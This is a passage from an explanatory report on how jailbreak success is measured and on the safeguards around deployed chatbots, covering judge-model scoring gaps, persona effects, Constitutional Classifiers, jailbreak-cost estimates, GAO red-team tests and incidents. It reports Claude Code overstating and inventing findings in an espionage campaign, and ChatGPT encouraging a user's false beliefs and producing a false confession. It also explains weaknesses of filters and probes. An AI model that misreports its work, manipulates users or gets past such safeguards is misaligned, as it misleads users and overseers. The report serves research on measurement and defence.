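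Liu and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. Their judge compared each answer with a reference that listed what a real answer had to cover. They tested five jailbreak methods on four models with 200 requests, and five graduate students labelled the results by majority vote. The table gives success rates averaged over the 20 combinations of method and model.

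| Who or what scored the answers | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 38.6 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 35.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1 |
| Human raters | 11.1 |
| Judge with a reference | 9.7 |

The reference-based rate was within 3.5 points of the human rate in every combination. Without the reference, the average nearly doubled, to 18.5%. Apart from refusals, most failures were vague or off-topic, and few were labeled incorrect. But the judge checked for correctness last, so an answer that was both vague and wrong counted as unhelpful. The low share of incorrect answers therefore doesn't show that the rest were accurate. The four models (Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini) were also already old when the study appeared, and newer models may drift less.

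*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BabyBLUE, a benchmark that checks answers for coherence, runs any code they contain, and compares factual claims with reference material from experts. In a sample of 200 answers, experts judged 90 to be harmful. HarmBench's classifier wrongly labelled 40 of the other 110 as harmful, while BabyBLUE wrongly labelled 11. HarmBench's classifier missed 20 of the harmful answers and BabyBLUE missed 22.

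### What this does to quoted success rates

If people accept 11.1% of answers and GPT-4 accepts 38.6%, at most 29% of the answers GPT-4 counts as successes would also count as successes to people. Dividing published rates by about three and a half would not correct them, because the error varies too much between jailbreaks. On GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4 judge gave a jailbreak that uses code a success rate of 43.0% and one that uses nested fiction 17.0%. The human raters gave them 5.0% and 9.5%, which reverses the ranking.

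Better reporting can reduce the problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry benchmarking group, sends each request on its own and inside a jailbreak, and uses human-labelled answers to calibrate its automated judges.

### Harmful answers counted as failures

Judge models can also undercount compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight judge models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasive answers, compliance and gibberish. The share they labeled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. In a second set of 900, the reference judge, a version of Gemini, labeled 128 answers compliant, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B labeled none. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers because most were clear refusals.

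When the small judges missed a compliant answer, they usually labelled it evasive. The scoring instructions described evasive answers as retreating into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. The small judges apparently based their labels on the fiction or disclaimer, even when the answer also contained harmful detail. Two of them labelled none of the 26 compliant answers to prompts with a fictional frame as compliant. Even the reference judge may have undercounted compliance. In samples of about 90 to 100 answers from each set, people found weighted compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with the reference judge's 16.5% and 14.9% on the same answers.

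This could distort a test of an override instruction that forbids disclaimers. If the instruction removes the disclaimer but leaves the information unchanged, a small judge model might still reclassify the answer from evasive to compliant. The instruction would then appear to have elicited information that the model was already providing.

Strict scoring for accuracy has a similar drawback. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for biological weapons, whatever the quality of its answer. SEAV would count a wrong answer to such a request as a failed jailbreak, even though the model broke its policy by answering. A knowledgeable reader might also use the good parts of a partly wrong answer and correct the rest, while another reader might follow the wrong parts and get hurt.

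The right standard depends on the purpose. A developer checking whether a model follows its rules should count every answer that should have been a refusal. Someone estimating what an attacker could achieve should also check whether those answers are accurate and complete. Someone who hopes an override instruction will make answers more reliable needs to know how often the answers are wrong, and neither success rate is enough for that.

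### Personas and factual accuracy

Override prompts often give the model a persona. Researchers have measured how personas affect accuracy, but mostly with ordinary ones such as experts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas across six models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

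On open-ended tasks marked by a judge model, the expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and science, and lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. The researchers attribute the gain in science to a format that the judge scored higher, not to added knowledge. A persona can therefore raise the scores a judge gives while making the model worse at choosing the right answer on a test.

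Some of the loss on MMLU may come from adding text of any kind to the prompt, rather than from the character. The baseline had no persona, and longer personas lowered scores more. In the two reasoning models tested, every persona raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it suited the task, which also suggests that the added text mattered more than the character.

Personas raise accuracy in some models and lower it in others. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Every persona improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, by an average of 10.4 points. A model with Africa-specific training lost five or six points with every persona, from a baseline of 93.2%. GPT-OSS 120B changed by only 0.3 points. The choice of persona made little difference, especially in the frontier models, where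 accuracy varied by at most 0.8 points between personas.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that describing the user can also change a model's accuracy on factual questions. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, descriptions unrelated to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 55% relative to the baseline, while relevant ones improved most models' results. Override prompts that introduce the user as a developer or safety tester may therefore also affect accuracy through that description.

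None of these studies tested an "unrestricted" persona. They make it reasonable to expect some effect on accuracy, but they don't predict its size or even its direction on a particular model.

### Forbidding warnings and hedges

Many override prompts also tell the model not to add warnings or express doubt. Wei and colleagues' test of phrasing rules on GPT-4 suggests that such instructions can help end refusals. Their effect on accuracy is less clear, and the studies above didn't measure it.

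Removing hedges could mislead a reader even if the answers stayed the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and hedges on 30 of them. It gets 63 of the 70 unhedged answers right and 15 of the 30 hedged ones. A reader who relies only on the unhedged answers will be wrong 10% of the time. If a prompt removes the hedges and changes nothing else, the reader can no longer tell which answers are doubtful, and one who relies on all of them will be wrong 22% of the time. If the hedges were boilerplate, equally common on right and wrong answers, removing them would do no harm. Chat models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, so the real harm could be anywhere between these cases.

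The ban might also change the answers themselves, because a model that isn't allowed to say it doesn't know may make something up instead. Kabir and Tiganj trained models to comply with harmful requests, and those models invented far more answers. This is only weak evidence about prompts, though, because the training changed the models' weights.

Models may also invent secrets for a similar reason. A request to reveal hidden rules or suppressed knowledge assumes that they exist, and a model that accepts this assumption will tend to supply some. Some of what it reports could be true, since many products do have a hidden system prompt. Researchers could measure the invention by writing the system prompt themselves, asking the model to reveal it with and without an override instruction, and counting the rules in the answer that they never wrote. If they used no system prompt, every operator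 instruction the model reported would be made up.

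## Tests and incidents in deployed products

The language model is only one part of a chatbot product. When someone types an override instruction, other programs may screen the request before the model answers, check the answer while the model is writing it, and review the conversation afterwards.

### Layers around the model

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic combines safety training with classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. The classifiers are smaller AI systems outside the model that can block an exchange while it is happening. Anthropic uses offline monitoring to look for misuse afterwards, and access controls to limit who can use a version with fewer restrictions.

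*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, also mentions monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Such a monitor might catch a jailbreak that the model has already accepted, because the model's reasoning often spells out what the user wants, even when the user has disguised the request.

If a prompt overcomes the model's own refusal 90% of the time and gets past the filters 5% of the time, it works 4.5% of the time, assuming the two are independent. They probably aren't, because a blunt demand to ignore safety rules is easy for a filter to detect, while a disguise that gets past the filter may also stop the model from understanding the question.

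Account suspension limits how often someone can try. If each attempt works with probability p, and each failure leads to suspension with probability b, the chance of a success before suspension is

p / [p + (1 − p) × b].

If each try has a 2% chance of working (p = 0.02) and a 5% chance of leading to a ban (b = 0.05), a user has a 29% chance of succeeding before being banned. With 100 tries and no risk of a ban, the chance would be 87%. A banned user may be able to open another account or do without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned user with links to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway.

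### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It writes a list of rules in ordinary language, for instance allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemical agents. It then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the filters on them. (Anthropic calls the list a constitution, but it is separate from the longer document of that name about how Claude should behave.)

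According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

The first version checked the request and the answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this by making each of them look harmless on its own. The newer system has two stages:

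1. A linear probe reads the model's activations in every exchange, which costs very little because the model computes them anyway.
2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier reads the answer together with the request. The system combines its score with the probe's and decides whether to block.

At token t, the probe computes the score

z_t = W · ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t contains the activations from one or more layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b (not the suspension rate above). During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over several consecutive tokens, so that a single misleading token doesn't mark a whole answer as harmful.

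Getting the model to stop refusing may not be enough, partly because the probe can act on the model's internal signal for harm. Zhao and colleagues found that this signal sometimes stays high in a model that has stopped refusing.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by having people search for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a technique as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

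| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are too small to rank the later versions. If the final system had the same flaw rate as the one above it in the table, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing one flaw or none in 198,000 independent attempts. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%.

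In these tests, no technique got the final system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. None succeeded against the two-stage version without the probe either, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who does the testing.

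Disguising a prompt to get past the filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a graduate-level science test using two of the disguises that had worked against the oldest system. The model normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. Stronger models lose much less accuracy under most jailbreaks.

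The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues call it the flag rate in a shadow deployment, where the filter ran on real traffic without blocking anything. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the two rates can't differ by much.

### The same model behind different filters

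Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. Fable has stronger safeguards. When its filters flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker Claude model answers instead. The November versions work the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A user therefore can't get the less restricted version by prompting Fable, because the main difference is in programs that the model does not control.

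Shortly after Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and announced that they had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The company added that nearly all language models have the known weakness that they can be talked out of refusals, and that doing this to Fable 5 leaves its separate classifiers running.

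Anthropic was judging its own product, so its verdict deserves some caution. But screenshots are poor evidence when a product can switch models mid-conversation. Anthropic notifies users of the switch, but a screenshot may omit the notice. Anyone who tests an override instruction on such a product should record which model gave each answer.

Researchers at Amazon found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the bypass, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

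Developers can move this boundary in either direction. At launch, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic, but they blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in August. A user who asked about a lab result in July, then asked again in August with an override instruction added, might have got a better answer because of the retraining and mistakenly credited the instruction.

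For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also said the safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. "Critical" is the top level on Anthropic's draft scale, so the report doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. The scale covers cybersecurity and rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of what the model said. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

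### What it costs to break a product

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into their basic techniques, built a program that recombines them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The estimates assume the attacker has the same program.

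| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated above $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, $24 was enough to jailbreak Grok 4.5. Some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. The figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and on some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

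The large gap is consistent with the 23-model test, in which one template succeeded completely on some models and failed completely on others. Asking whether a prompt "works on AI" therefore means little without naming the product. But $14,000 is an estimate for one program and its set of techniques, so another method may be cheaper. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organization behind the leaderboard, and was thus acknowledging that its result was not a guarantee.

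The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies said that the team had jailbroken every model it had tested, but that the work had become much harder. One model took about 10 minutes with an already public attack, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

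Davies attributes most of this progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a competition run by the institute and the security company Gray Swan, models that did better on a science test were only slightly better at resisting attacks. Protection is also concentrated where developers have invested. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for a narrow class of biological requests, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. This partly explains why social media is full of successful jailbreaks while companies report that almost no attacks succeed.

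Different definitions of "universal jailbreak" add to the confusion. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues looked for techniques that could get a model to answer all eight of their questions, and in an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten of its questions. Davies uses the term for a method that keeps producing accurate harmful information over many interactions. A prompt that meets none of these definitions could still get a user the answer they wanted.

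### The GAO tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested four products as such a user might. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the products produced information for an attack with explosives, and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid.

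All four products' safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got past them with common techniques. Each product produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after checking them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO says assembling it without the products might take weeks or months.

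GAO's results and the leaderboard could both be right, even though Claude and ChatGPT's developers did so well on the leaderboard. GAO needed one plan from each product, not a technique that works across a whole domain. A jailbreak that succeeds on half the requests in a domain is not universal by FAR.AI's standard, but it might be enough to get a single plan. Human investigators can also adapt to each refusal, whereas the leaderboard estimates the cost of an automated search.

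The models and subjects also differed. GAO ran its tests in the spring, before Fable 5 came out in June. FAR.AI's subjects included explosives, but Davies found that the strongest filters cover narrower areas. A request to assemble public information about a physical target may fall outside them.

GAO's results also can't be used to rank the four products. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO assigned the products to the two scenarios at random and identified them only by letter in its summary. Because GAO tested each product on only one scenario, a difference between two products could come from the scenario's subject. The investigators used several techniques, so the tests don't isolate the effect of an override instruction.

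### An agent that invented its findings

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. It got Claude to comply by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign.

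Claude complied, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its findings, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

The case shows that a jailbroken model can work on a real task for a long time, appear competent, and still report things that aren't true. It doesn't show that the deception made Claude unreliable. Agents also overstate their results in legitimate work, the models of 2025 were much weaker than current ones, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison with Claude doing the same tasks for an honest client.

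GAO judged its plans to be sound, so a jailbroken model's answers can also be right. But GAO needed surveillance and experts to establish that, and the spies had to try the login details. Neither could tell from the text alone. An ordinary user who gets a confident answer after an override instruction usually has no such way to check it.

### Users who believed they had found a hidden self

Other incidents involved false beliefs rather than forbidden information. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on people who had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing hidden truths to them. One of them, an accountant in New York, had asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation, and over the following days it encouraged him to believe that he was trapped in a false world. When he became suspicious and accused it of lying, it said that it had manipulated him and 12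 other people and was now reforming itself, which he also believed.

The accountant had suggested that ChatGPT was a liar, and it produced a confession to match, much as it had produced the story of a false world. It had no access to information about what had happened to 12 other users. The confession is what many people hope to get from an override instruction, because the chatbot appeared to stop pretending and tell the truth.

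Another man in Hill's article believed that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot and killed him during the crisis that followed. His father said he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Nobody can tell from one case how much the chatbot contributed, but it shows that believing in a hidden self is not always harmless.

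These users were probably talking to a character. Lu and colleagues found that conversations like theirs can draw a model away from its Assistant persona. A chatbot that agrees it has a secret self may even be showing the influence of human feedback rather than escaping from it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The accountant's conversations took place after that update was withdrawn, so it doesn't explain them directly.

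### What single cases cannot show

An incident can show that a behavior is possible but not how often it happens, because people post striking conversations and nobody counts the refusals, jokes and ordinary answers. Without a control, it also can't show that the override instruction caused the behavior.

How companies handle jailbreak reports also skews the public record of serious jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks about weapons, but require participants to sign agreements that can keep even fixed flaws secret. Developers also grade the severity of the reports they receive, and have an incentive to grade it low. Most other companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. So the most dangerous findings may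 stay secret, some flaws may go unfixed for a long time, and weak or misunderstood jailbreaks can circulate freely.

### Building on an override instruction

The first problem with using such a prompt regularly, perhaps inside one's own application, is that the product keeps changing. The developer can retrain a filter without changing the model, as Anthropic did twice with Fable 5 in about six weeks. A prompt that depends on a gap in the filter can then suddenly stop working, and tests on the underlying model would not detect the failure.

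A switch to a weaker model may be harder to notice than a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most Claude applications, requests flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5. Developers using the API have to configure this switch themselves. If an override instruction makes a filter more likely to flag a request, the user could get a weaker model than they would have without the instruction. No published test seems to have measured this, but it would be easy to compare how often the switch happens in each case.

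A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges would block about five a day in an application that handles 10,000 harmless exchanges daily. A fixed override instruction would appear in every exchange, so if it triggered the filter, it could affect far more of them.

An operator also risks having its account suspended for repeated attempts to get around safeguards. Every customer of the application would then lose access, including those who asked for nothing unusual. Conversations with Fable models must by default be stored for 30 days for safety monitoring, so the developer may later notice an instruction that worked when it was sent.

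Because the product changes, anyone who relies on an override instruction should also keep checking how it affects accuracy. The test questions should include some that the model ought to decline or answer with "I don't know", because a prompt that discourages refusals may do the most harm on those questions. If the answers are equally accurate with and without the instruction, it has done no measurable harm, but there may also be no reason to keep it.

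### Defaults that users and operators may change

Users can get much of what they want from an override instruction just by asking, because OpenAI's Model Spec lets them change many defaults. Only the operator can change some defaults, and the operator can also stop users from changing others. Guidelines, which have the lowest authority, are mostly about style, and context can override them without an explicit instruction.

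A specific request, such as "Criticise this harshly and don't soften it", also avoids the risk that a sweeping one will override the model's default of truthfulness.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly lets operators adjust Claude's defaults within limits set by Anthropic, and users adjust them within limits set by the operator. By default, users can ask for crude language or blunt feedback. A user discussing personal troubles can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of danger. Claude should look more carefully at requests to loosen its behaviour than at requests to be more cautious.

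The constitution also addresses some override instructions directly. An operator may give Claude another name and personality, but may not use the persona to make it abandon its principles. Anthropic also wants Claude to resist attempts to destabilise its values through role play, persistent pressure or appeals to a different "true self". A user who tells Claude that its training hides its real self is therefore making an appeal that Anthropic has specifically taught it to distrust, even if the user only wants a franker answer.

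Security teams and life scientists whose professional work the filters block can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes. Those accepted can use the stronger capabilities of Mythos and other models without a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that researchers who want to study the flaws can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement.

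Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules include a setting that returns the model to its state before human-feedback training. Anyone who wants to see how a base model behaves can download one from an open family such as Olmo 3 and compare its answers with the finished assistant's.
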